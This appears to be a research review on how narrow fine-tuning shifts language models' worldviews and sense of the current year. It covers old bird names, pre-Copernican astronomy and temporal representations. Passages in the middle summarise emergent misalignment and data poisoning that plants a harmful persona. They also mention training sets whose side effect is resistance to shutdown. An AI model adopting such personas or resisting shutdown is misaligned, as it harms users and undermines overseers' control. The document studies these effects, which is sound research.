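The behavioural tests use another language model to grade the replies, and that judge may mistake period prose for commitment or an evasive answer for agreement. In a safety test, Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that their judge had labelled irrelevant replies such as "How can I help you?" as safe. Such incoherent replies made up 30% of the base model's safe responses before the researchers excluded them. A judge is especially likely to make these errors when grading base models because they often don't answer the question.

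Excluding ambiguous replies can also distort a result. If 30 of 100 replies assume an aether, 20 assume modern physics and 50 are unclear, the model reasons from the aether in 30% of all replies but in 60% of the clear ones. Slocum and colleagues skip ambiguous answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues label hedging and incoherence separately and count only explicit defences.

The usual safeguard against a judge's errors is a second judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on 5,450 responses in the safety test, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91, but two models from one developer may make the same mistakes. It helps more to have the same judge grade the original model and the matched false statements, because an error that affects all of them equally cancels out in the comparison. An error that occurs only with Victorian prose does not cancel out, so people have to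 read a sample of the replies to detect it.

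## Can a few narrow examples bring out a whole worldview?

In the simplest attempt to bring out a period worldview, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on bird names. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) reports that the model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

### Old bird names

The chat model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The training set had 208 examples. In each, the user asked for the name of a bird species, and the reply was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. Training used LoRA and went through the set three times.

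Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects. It answered that the US has 38 states and gave the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They repeated selected experiments on a range of open models, so the results are unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4.1.

The natural control is a model fine-tuned in the same way on modern bird names. Training on hundreds of one-line replies to the same request may weaken a chat model's usual style whatever the replies are, and so make many kinds of unusual answers more likely. Nineteenth-century answers are therefore evidence for a period effect only to the extent that the model trained on old names gives them more often than the control does.

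In a companion experiment, the researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that once belonged to Germany and now belong to Poland or Czechia, and it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced the effect on a smaller chat model, Qwen3-14B. Its training examples only matched numbers with cities, such as 91 with Danzig, and contained no nationalist text, but the model still brought up German nationalism and the history of the imperial and Nazi periods without being asked.

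In a third experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish. It then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. To see what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that tend to respond to recognisable topics. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, while features related to Israeli food had not. This suggests that the model had not simply learned a rule about food. Several disparate features seemed to contribute, so the analysis didn't identify a single feature that makes the model answer as an Israeli speaker.

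### Why the change was not limited to birds

The explanation that Betley and colleagues offer is Bayesian, and starts from the same update as the mixture view. A modern assistant would be extremely unlikely to answer only with archaic bird names, so the training data are far more probable if the assistant is a nineteenth-century speaker. But a third possibility fits them equally well, namely a speaker who belongs to the nineteenth century when asked about birds and to the present otherwise. Let $D$ be the training data and $H_{19}$, $H_{\text{birds}}$ and $H_{\text{now}}$ the three hypotheses. Then

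$$P(D \mid H_{19}) \approx P(D \mid H_{\text{birds}}) \gg P(D \mid H_{\text{now}})$$

and the odds between the broad and the narrow hypothesis after training are

$$\frac{P(H_{19} \mid D)}{P(H_{\text{birds}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_{19})}{P(D \mid H_{\text{birds}})} \cdot \frac{P(H_{19})}{P(H_{\text{birds}})} \approx \frac{P(H_{19})}{P(H_{\text{birds}})}$$

More examples of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, just as they cannot distinguish the Victorian from the modern novelist. Whether the model should answer medical questions as a Victorian would therefore depends only on the prior.

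Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad hypothesis has the higher prior because the narrow one is more complex in a way that fine-tuning penalises, even though it looks easy to learn when every training prompt is a request for a bird. They cite earlier work on malicious medical advice, where models that gave bad advice only about medicine needed larger weights than models that gave it about everything, at the same level of success on the training data. Nobody had made that comparison for bird names when Betley and colleagues wrote.

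They also trace the prior to the pretraining text, which contains many nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, but, they suppose, none who turn Victorian only when asked to name a bird. GPT-4.1 should therefore devote more of its capacity to representing speakers who are consistently Victorian. A brief LoRA run on 208 examples probably can't add much that the model didn't already have. A reader who commented on the post explained this in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular function. Gradient descent strengthens whatever already makes the right token likelier, and a circuit for talking like a Victorian is available from the start. The same reader added that the model may also be learning narrow rules, which we would be less likely to notice because their effects are less dramatic.

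I wouldn't grant the researchers the "none" so readily, if only because some people collect old natural history books and quote from them. A modern person reading names aloud from an 1840s bird guide fits the training data perfectly.

Such readers usually say what they are quoting, though, and giving the names without comment is more typical of someone who ordinarily uses them. One could test whether the prior comes from text by first training a model on documents about a modern birdwatching club that insists on old names. If the prior does come from text, fine-tuning that model on the same 208 examples should produce fewer answers about telegraphs.

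### What the explanation predicts for mixed data

Nothing in the training set favored modern answers on other subjects. Suppose the broad hypothesis starts out 1,000 times more likely than the narrow one. Now mix ordinary modern answers about cooking or tax in with the bird names, each 20 times more likely under the narrow hypothesis. The first such answer cuts the odds to 50 to 1, the second cuts them to 2.5 to 1, and the third puts the narrow hypothesis ahead by 8 to 1. A real network would need more than three, since gradient descent takes smaller steps than Bayes' rule, but adding modern answers should still shift it toward the narrow hypothesis.

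Another reader of the post pointed out that if the narrow behaviour really is more complex for the model to represent, a model trained on the mixture should need more bird names to become equally good at producing them. This would be a better test than whether the model stops mentioning the telegraph, which almost any theory predicts once the model has practised modern answers. Mixing in modern answers about only a few subjects would also be informative. If a model that practised modern answers only on politics gave up its Victorian politics but kept its Victorian medicine, it would have learned something more divisible than a single Victorian speaker.

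Models can at least learn to confine a persona to particular contexts. The paper's data-poisoning experiments showed this with a harmful persona, which a model adopted after fine-tuning on individually harmless answers.

All this reasoning came after the result, as Betley and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish explaining a generalisation afterwards from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset. The prior has no independent measurement, so if the model had used old names only for birds, one could have said that the narrow rule was simpler because all the prompts were the same.

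### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training with a broad effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They published the result in *Nature* in January 2026. Other researchers have produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar material. Betley and colleagues now regard emergent misalignment as one instance of the phenomenon they found with bird names, in which a model extends a new behaviour far beyond the narrow setting where it learned it.

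Because so many groups have studied it, emergent misalignment offers measurements of breadth that the bird names lack. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports. They compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate in others such as cooking and home repairs, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates roughly follow

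$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, for instance, a model that is unsafe half the time on medicine would be unsafe 31% of the time on the other subject. For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families lay near one line, though the fit was looser when the researchers predicted a model they had left out.

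This gives a rough check on the idea that training favours broad solutions because they need smaller weights. If so, a stronger penalty on large weights should favour the broad behaviour and change the line. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope $\beta$ differed by at most 0.13 between settings of weight decay, the standard penalty of this kind. This result does not support the idea, but it does not rule it out either, because weight decay may have little effect in a short training run. The choice of which layers to train made more difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. The data were the same, so some of the breadth must come from how the network learns.

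How far a trained behavior spreads also depends on the trait. Models trained to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on other subjects, regardless of which layers the training changed. It is unclear whether a historical period spreads more like bad advice or like flattery. Plotting how often models use old bird names against how often they give nineteenth-century answers on other subjects would show which it resembles.

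If the fragment view is right, the change should weaken as questions become less similar to the training examples, and a further result fits this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between each test prompt and the training prompts in the original model's activations. In all twelve settings, misaligned answers became rarer as this distance grew, while models without the harmful training showed almost no such relationship.

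### How coherent is the elicited century?

What Betley and colleagues call a nineteenth-century persona could be a set of behaviours and characters that share only the assumption that it is the nineteenth century, rather than a single coherent character. The sample answers support this. In them the US has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889, and the telegraph is a recent invention, though Morse's line between Washington and Baltimore opened in 1844. By the time there were 38 states, the telegraph was more than thirty years old, and the telephone would have been a better choice of recent invention.

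This disagreement is compatible with the mixture view, in which each conversation may draw a different speaker. For example, a model might be equally likely to answer as someone from the 1840s or the 1880s. Two answers in the same conversation would always agree on the decade if the speaker were drawn once per conversation, but only half the time if the speaker were drawn again for each answer. Asking both questions in one conversation could therefore help distinguish these cases, though the second answer might match the first merely because the first is in the prompt. To control for that, one could put the same first answer into a conversation with the original GPT-4.1 and check whether its next answer fits the same decade.

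A measure of spread in years would also help. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models keep to a given date, reports an error of about 105 years for the small base model Qwen2.5 7B and 84 years for the chat version of the 72B model. For Kimi K3, a much stronger model, the error is under seven years. Models that differ this much in their grasp of dates are very unlikely to portray a century equally coherently after the same training on birds.

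A more basic reason for caution is that the number of states and the age of the telegraph are facts about the date. A model that had changed only its belief about the current year could work out both from a modern knowledge of history. To show a nineteenth-century worldview, it would also have to make the mistakes people of the period made, such as blaming malaria on bad air. An answer about states also doesn't show whether modern knowledge will leak into other answers. A model may answer "38" and still explain antibiotics when a question calls for them.

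### Other routes to the nineteenth century

Old names are only one of many kinds of data with this effect. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small training sets that look like ordinary assistant training data but produce a chosen behaviour. One of their eight target behaviours was answering as if from the nineteenth century. They found at least 517 training sets for each behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. Of the nineteenth-century sets, 85% also significantly raised the rate of such answers in all five other models they tried, from the Llama and Qwen families. The average over all eight behaviours was 72%.

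The search selected these sets for their effect, so they don't show that ordinary data often turn models Victorian. They do raise a problem for the Bayesian explanation. Bird names point plainly to a period, but language models that inspected the new training sets often failed to guess the resulting behaviour. A defender could answer that weak evidence adds up. If a Victorian speaker were only 10% more likely to produce each of 150 examples, and the examples were independent, that speaker would be about 1.6 million times more likely to produce the whole set. Transfer between models gives this reply some support. Across all behaviours, 84% of the sets whose effect the automated inspectors guessed correctly worked on all five other models, compared with 53% of those whose effect every inspector missed. This suggests that cues one model can detect are more likely to affect another.

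Ye and colleagues describe the rates of these effects as often modest in absolute terms, and some training sets failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. An average rate also doesn't show how the answers are spread across questions. A model that gives nineteenth-century answers 20% of the time may give them occasionally on every question, as it would if a Victorian speaker sometimes took over. Or it may always give them on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest, which would look more like a set of local rules.

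Most of the sets induced more than one of the eight behaviours, so it was unclear what a correct prediction meant. When Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the sets to machine learning researchers, the researchers named a behaviour that the set induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%, but much of its success came from naming resistance to shutdown, a side effect that two thirds of these sets shared.

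### Sports teams and political opinions

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, had predicted that a model fine-tuned to like teams from the American South would become more conservative, and that one fine-tuned to like teams from coastal states would become more liberal, but the results gave this little support. The prediction applied the reasoning of the bird-names experiment to region, and Terry registered the nine test questions beforehand.

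Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, on 99 Southern examples and another on 98 coastal ones. Each example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, with a team's name as the reply. Terry then had the models rate their support for topics such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties from 0 to 9, and compared the probabilities they assigned to the digits. The original model put more than 95% on one digit for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread the probability more widely, and the centre of the distribution sometimes moved by several points, but the two models changed in much the same way. For example, both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original model did.

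When asked to elaborate, the models often gave explanations that did not support their answers. The Southern model sometimes rated gay marriage at 1 and then wrote that marriage equality is a basic human right, or that it had meant 9. The coastal model was even less coherent, and its explanation for one rating on abortion was a remark about anxiety and taco ingredients. These responses fail the tests for a coherent world model at the first step of inference.

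Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model normally denies having, or that the wider spread of answers is noise. A third model trained on teams from all over the country would have helped to distinguish these possibilities from an effect of region. The data may also explain why the results differ from those for the bird names. One Victorian naturalist could have given all 208 bird names, but no one person would have 99 favourite teams, and a liking for Clemson football is much weaker evidence about someone's views on abortion than an obsolete bird name is about the century. On the mixture view, training sets that fit no particular speaker should produce muddled results, as they did here, though this is also an explanation after the fact.

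### Opinion surveys and general knowledge

Narrow training can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to any speaker. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned the small chat model Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The model was trained to match the whole distribution of human answers. If 54% of respondents called education spending a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority, the model should assign those probabilities to the letters A and B. It learned to do this fairly well, even for questions outside the training set.

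Jo then tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from mathematics to law. On almost all of the 15 randomly chosen subjects shown, it gave fewer correct answers and was less certain of them. Jo suggests that because both tasks consist of choosing letters, training on one confused the model about the other. Another possibility is that the model took on the average respondent's knowledge along with their opinions. Its replies to eight open questions, including one about the capital of France, showed no discernible change. This fits Jo's explanation, though eight easy questions are a poor test of general knowledge.

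The answer format explains the loss of certainty almost by itself, since the training rewarded the model for spreading probability over several letters. It explains the wrong answers less easily, because spreading probability more evenly doesn't change which letter is most likely. The training must also have changed the letters' ranking, perhaps by teaching the model that A and B are popular. Shuffling the options, or asking the same exam questions without letters, would show whether the model had lost the knowledge.

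For comparison, Jo trained the same model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which ask for short open answers, such as something people read besides books. Accuracy on MMLU rose. Jo suggests that the different format did no damage and that the everyday facts may have helped, but says neither explanation has been tested. But the fine-tuned model broke off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines, apparently because it had learned that replies should be short.

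Training on surveys also seemed to transfer beliefs between subjects. When Jo trained the model on one subject at a time, its answers moved closer to the human distribution on nearly every other subject. Format could also explain part of this. Flattening the original model's probabilities by the same factor on every question reduced its average distance from the human answers from 0.22 to 0.17, without teaching it anybody's opinions. The gains were largest between related subjects, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Flattening alone would not explain this unless the questions about trust had the most room for improvement.

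## Can fine-tuning return a model to an earlier time?

Fine-tuning on 208 short examples with old bird names moved a chat model toward the nineteenth century. A more direct method is to train a model on what people wrote before some discovery and check whether it explains the world without that discovery. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, did this with astronomy from before Copernicus, who in 1543 replaced the Earth with the Sun as the centre of the planets' motions.

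### Pre-Copernican astronomy

De Bernardis trained two models on the same small collection of ancient and medieval works in English translation, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*. The first had 110 million parameters, and its earlier training text contained no modern astronomy, as far as filtering could ensure. De Bernardis used it to test whether heliocentric ideas can emerge from geocentric text. The second was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that almost certainly learned modern astronomy in pretraining, which let De Bernardis examine what fine-tuning does to a model that already contains both systems.

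De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the fixed weights in four bits each. One version was trained for 500 steps and another for 1,000, or about eight million tokens. Each model then continued 112 unfinished sentences five times, producing 560 passages. The sentences were divided equally among astronomy, declarative statements, questions and general subjects. Many of the astronomy prompts described something that both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems can explain, such as the planets' apparent backward motion. Ptolemy explained it with small circles carried on larger ones, and Copernicus with the Earth overtaking a slower planet or being overtaken by a faster one.

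A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each passage's explanatory frame and stance separately, because a passage can explain the sky in a medieval way without making clear where the Earth is. The frame is premodern if the passage relies on machinery such as celestial spheres or epicycles, and modern if it relies on orbits around the Sun. The stance is geocentric if the passage clearly supports a central or stationary Earth, heliocentric if it clearly supports a moving Earth, and ambiguous if it discusses astronomy without clearly supporting either. After 1,000 steps, for example, the fine-tuned model attributed the Sun's yearly path to "the motion of the earth" in antique prose with a muddled account of the solstices. The judge labelled this passage premodern and heliocentric.

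### Where the extra geocentric answers came from

Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps raised the share of geocentric passages from 8.2% to 15.9%. The two labels make it possible to ask why. Every geocentric passage either has a premodern frame or doesn't, so

$$P(\text{geo}) = P(\text{pre})\,P(\text{geo} \mid \text{pre}) + P(\text{not pre})\,P(\text{geo} \mid \text{not pre})$$

The last factor is between zero and about one per cent in every model, so the first product accounts for nearly everything:

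| Qwen2.5-7B | P(pre) | P(geo given pre) | Product | Measured P(geo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.9% | 24.3% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| 500 steps | 64.5% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 steps | 65.4% | 23.5% | 15.4% | 15.9% |

(De Bernardis elsewhere gives the first figure as 35.2%, but the results for the four groups of prompts average to 30.9%.)

Premodern passages became twice as common, while the chance that such a passage was geocentric stayed about the same. If fine-tuning had changed only the frame, the formula, with 1% for the last factor, would give 0.654 × 0.243 + 0.346 × 0.01, or 16.2%, which accounts for the whole rise. If it had changed only the stance within each frame, the result would be 0.309 × 0.235 + 0.691 × 0.01, or 8.0%, which is no rise.

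The separate prompt groups suggest that the average did not stay constant merely because the mix of prompts changed. If nearly all geocentric passages are premodern, the share of premodern passages that are geocentric went from roughly 35% to 31% for astronomy prompts, from 34% to 27% for declarative prompts and from 15% to 16% for questions. The overall figure is still imprecise because it rests on about 173 premodern passages before training and 366 after. Given sampling error alone, the true share could have changed by seven or eight percentage points in either direction.

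On the mixture view, we should expect this if fine-tuning raises the weight of a speaker the model already had. De Bernardis similarly concludes that the base model already contained historical astronomy and that fine-tuning made it more likely to sample from it. The base model's output supports the first claim, because it produced geocentric passages without fine-tuning when given a suitably old-fashioned opening.

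The share of heliocentric passages within the premodern frame, however, fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, and uncommitted passages took up most of the difference. De Bernardis reports this fall but still describes the link between frame and stance as largely unchanged. That is true of the geocentric share, but among premodern passages that took a side, the proportion that were geocentric rose from about two thirds before fine-tuning to over nine tenths afterwards. This could be a gain in coherence, since the Earth does not orbit in Ptolemy's astronomy. The model could also have learned to avoid the question, as scholastic authors often seem to.

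The share of modern-framed passages that were heliocentric also stayed at about two thirds after fine-tuning. But the fully trained model produced only 15 heliocentric passages in total, so the later figure is based on at most about 22 modern-framed passages.

### How far the result can be trusted

Frame and stance are partly connected by the definitions of the labels, because epicycles and nested spheres belong to geocentric astronomy. De Bernardis repeated the labelling with stricter definitions, under which old-fashioned vocabulary alone does not count as a premodern frame. With these definitions, the premodern share rose from about 23% before training to 56% after, and the geocentric share within it was 32% before and 33% after. The pattern still holds, although the same judge model applied both sets of definitions.

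That judge probably misclassified some period prose as commitment. In one passage, the base model wrote that common people know only by hearsay of a great sphere that revolves round the Earth, "for this is the popular opinion". The judge labelled the passage geocentric, though the narrator seems to look down on the view. Such errors may bias the comparison, because the trained models write far more period prose than the base model.

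All the prompts were also in a premodern style, which the small model needed and De Bernardis kept for Qwen so that the two could be compared. The experiment therefore measures what the model does once a prompt has suggested the Middle Ages. It doesn't show whether the same model would put the Earth at the centre if asked in modern English why Mars sometimes moves backward, or whether the change spread to other subjects, as it did with the bird names. On general prompts, the share of passages labelled premodern rose only from 3.6% to 7.1%, but the label is for explanations of the sky, so passages about anything else could hardly receive it.

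De Bernardis worked alone as an independent researcher, and the collection of texts was small because few pre-Copernican works are freely available in English translation. Later scholars made these translations, so the medieval style the model learned is partly the translators' own. A replication with other texts and human labels would be more useful than further analysis of these 560 passages.

### Can a model arrive at heliocentrism by itself?

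De Bernardis originally wanted to know whether a model trained only on geocentric astronomy could produce heliocentric ideas. Qwen can't be used to test this, because any heliocentric sentence it produces might come from its pretraining. The small model was meant to avoid this problem. Its general training text came from 2,851 books in Project Gutenberg, a free archive of mostly older works. De Bernardis excluded books on science and removed passages from the rest that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo, the Earth's orbit and related ideas. Each fine-tuning batch mixed four parts old astronomy with one part general English.

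The fine-tuned small model did sometimes put the Earth in motion. One continuation stated that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". The sentences around it were incoherent, and the judge gave about 94% of all passages a middling score for coherence. More telling is a comparison with the same model before it had seen any astronomy:

| Share of passages | Before astronomy | After astronomy |
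|---|---|---|
| Mention a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Entertain a moving Earth or central Sun | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Geocentric | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model mentioned a moving Earth less often after training on Ptolemy, which suggests that it did not derive the idea from the problems of Ptolemaic astronomy. The idea more likely came from the general text, which included fairly recent books and which a keyword filter could not clean completely. Ancient texts also discuss a moving Earth. In *De Caelo*, Aristotle reports that the Pythagoreans had the Earth travel around a central fire, and argues against them. Unless the filter removed such passages, a model could have learned the idea from them even though they reject it.

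The geocentric share also fell, even though the training books place the Earth at the centre. Hedging phrases such as "it would seem" and "according to" appeared in 20.2% of passages, up from 11.6%. The model had apparently learned how scholastic authors write but very little of what they believed. De Bernardis points out that a model this small, trained on roughly 30 million tokens, can't sustain an argument over several sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one could reach heliocentrism.

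### Answering as of an earlier year

A less distant past is easier to study, because the facts are on record and training data covers every recent year extensively. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could select which of these years Llama 2, a base model that is now several generations old, answers from. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. "Who is Britain's prime minister?" would qualify, because seven people held the office in that period. A manual check of 200 questions found 92.5% of them correct.

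None of the questions mentioned a date, so the answers showed which year the model used by default. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Zhao and colleagues suspect that recent years were underrepresented in the text, because people keep writing about any given year well after it ends.

They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers that were correct in a chosen year, again without mentioning the year. They scored the model's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. When 2022 was the target, the largest model's score against the facts of 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Its score against whichever year best fitted each answer hardly changed, from 55.9 to 55.4. This means the model gave about as many answers that had been right at some time, but more of them were right for 2022.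 Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed which stored answers the model selected much more than it taught the model new ones.

Several checks support this reading. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and accuracy improved no more on those most similar to the training questions than on the rest. Training on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model to a recent year, so practice with the format can't explain the effect. In a smaller version of the model, training on questions it could already answer worked slightly better than training on twice as many unselected ones.

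Fine-tuning could also move the model backward in time. When the target was 2010, the fine-tuned model scored 2.8 times as high as the original model against the facts of that year. But a prompt could achieve much of the same effect. Stating the target year and giving five worked examples brought the 2022 score to 27.4, almost as high as fine-tuning did, though fine-tuning had a clearer lead for 2021.

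Every test question was also of the same general kind as the training questions. A model could succeed with a rule such as "give the answer that was correct in 2010" without treating 2010 as the present. A model that did treat 2010 as the present would have to regard the 2012 London Olympics as a future event and use the future tense for 2015.

### Two current years in one model

The current year should be one of the simplest parts of a world model, because so much else follows from it. If a network stored the year in one place, changing it there would change everything the network derives from it. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a place in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* and found at least two notions of the year that behave independently.

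One is the year implied by verb tense (the researchers call it the associative current year). Given the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was" or "were". Given a year far enough ahead, it prefers "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first at which the past tense becomes less likely than the alternatives:

$$y^* = \min\{\,y : p(\text{past} \mid y) < p(\text{present or future} \mid y)\,\}$$

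In 13 base models, this year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training text. An established method, which selects the period whose documents the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on average. The other notion is the stated year (the declarative current year), which the researchers obtained from ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

The implied year and the stated year have different origins. Van Adrichem and colleagues followed OLMo2, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. During pretraining, the implied year of the one-billion-parameter model rose from 2021 to 2023 when its developers switched to a second collection of text. Simple counts of which tense follows which year in those collections showed the same rise. The stated year did not settle during pretraining. At the end, the ten prompts produced an average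 of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

After fine-tuning on instructions and answers, the first step toward a chat model, the model gave 2023 on every prompt. The researchers repeated this step with altered data to find out why. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model still gave one year on every prompt, but that year was 2021. When they shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that amount. So fine-tuning taught the model to answer the question consistently, and the years in the fine-tuning data largely determined the answer.

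A third source of evidence, the model's factual knowledge, agreed with neither of the other two. The researchers asked about 18 recurring events, such as the latest Summer Olympics, and worked out the year each answer implied. Base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of the prompts and an outdated one for 81%. This resembles the lag that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. In another test, the prompts named events instead of years, and the past tense dominated even for the 2026 Winter Olympics, an event dated years after the model's training text ended. Choosing the right tense requires recalling the event's date and comparing it with the present, and the models apparently did not combine these steps.

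### How the network computes each year

Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction that represents the implied year in the activations of the larger OLMo2 model, which has seven billion parameters. They ran the model on one prompt, for example about 1960, and replaced the activation along this direction with the one from another prompt, such as one about 2040. If the direction carries the relevant information, the predicted verb should change from "was" to "will". They found directions that worked at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. Random directions produced the expected tense in 14% of cases, exactly the share of cases in which both prompts had the same expected tense.

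The researchers compare this to factual recall, in which a network retrieves an attribute, such as a country's capital, from the name of the thing. Here the year corresponds to the name and the tense to the attribute. If the comparison is right, a network could store "past" as a separate fact about 1960, 1961, and so on, without representing a present to compare those years with. The implied year may therefore not be a stored date. On Andreas's scale, this would be closer to a look-up table than to an orrery.

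For the stated year, the researchers switched off small groups of layers at one token at a time and measured how much the answer changed. The most important positions depended on whether the prompt was a question or an unfinished line, and on whether it asked for the date or the year. Often the first token mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the tense task, the same kind of intervention consistently had the largest effect at the year tokens. This is reasonable evidence that the two tasks use different mechanisms, but the search for the stated year covered only one model and four styles of prompt, and it could have missed a shared mechanism spread over many layers.

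### Attempts to move both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to give the small OLMo2 model a new present. They used a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) that stated the year, fine-tuning data with shifted years, and two kinds of direct edit to the weights. One edit, called ROME, rewrites a single fact, here the sentence "The current year is". The other, MEMIT, changes many associations at once, here between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the stated year and then the implied one:

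| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
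| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

The figures for the system prompt come from a model fine-tuned with a prompt stating that the year was 2023, so it had learned to use such information. Across all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, its stated year was exactly right in 94.6% of cases. Without that preparation, the figure was 50.7%. The implied year was right in only six cases (1.7%). The prompt contributed little even to these matches, because the implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, a range that included some of the targets.

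Fine-tuning on shifted years produced exactly the target implied year in one of eight cases, 2029. The direction of the shift seems to matter, since all four past targets left the implied year at 2020, while the targets 2041 and 2058 moved it to 2040 and 2050. The model fine-tuned to return to 1988 therefore stated that year but still used the past tense for every year from 1989 to 2019.

In the models shifted forward, the tenses crossed over at about the right year but were badly wrong elsewhere. The researchers also measured how well the tenses fitted the target over the whole range of years, using cross-entropy, where lower is better. A model that gave both tenses equal probability for every year would score 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The models shifted toward 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, and even the model whose crossover matched its 2029 target exactly scored 0.81.

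Only editing the tenses reliably moved the implied year, to within six years of every target, and it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year did the reverse. Applying both edits to one model could perhaps set both years, but they would still be separate changes to separate things. Editing the tenses also required training sentences for most of the years between the old present and the new one, as one would expect if the network stores a tense for each year.

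The tense test may be unfair to prompting. A system prompt tells the assistant what year it is, but anyone could have written a sentence beginning "In 1995 there", and most people who have written such sentences did so after 1995. A model could accept that the conversation takes place in 1988 and still complete the sentence as it would typically appear in a document. Results from larger models give this objection some support. With a system prompt alone, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and had the right implied year for 53.3% of targets, so prompting can affect the test result. Size is not the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year just as reliably but had the right implied year for only 1.1%.

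### Instructions to forget

Forecasters have reason to want a model with no knowledge of events after a certain date. If a model was trained on text about the 2008 crash, its success at predicting that crash is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the chat models DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

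The instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases when the question was directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, and in about 70% for words that had acquired new meanings. It worked in only 19.2% of cases in the third set, which contained questions about events that a later, unmentioned event had altered. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff.

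To answer the Olympics question correctly, a model has to infer that the 2021 date depends on the pandemic and that the pandemic came after the cutoff. Someone in 2018 would not have needed to make these inferences. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, which fits this account. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on about half, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3.

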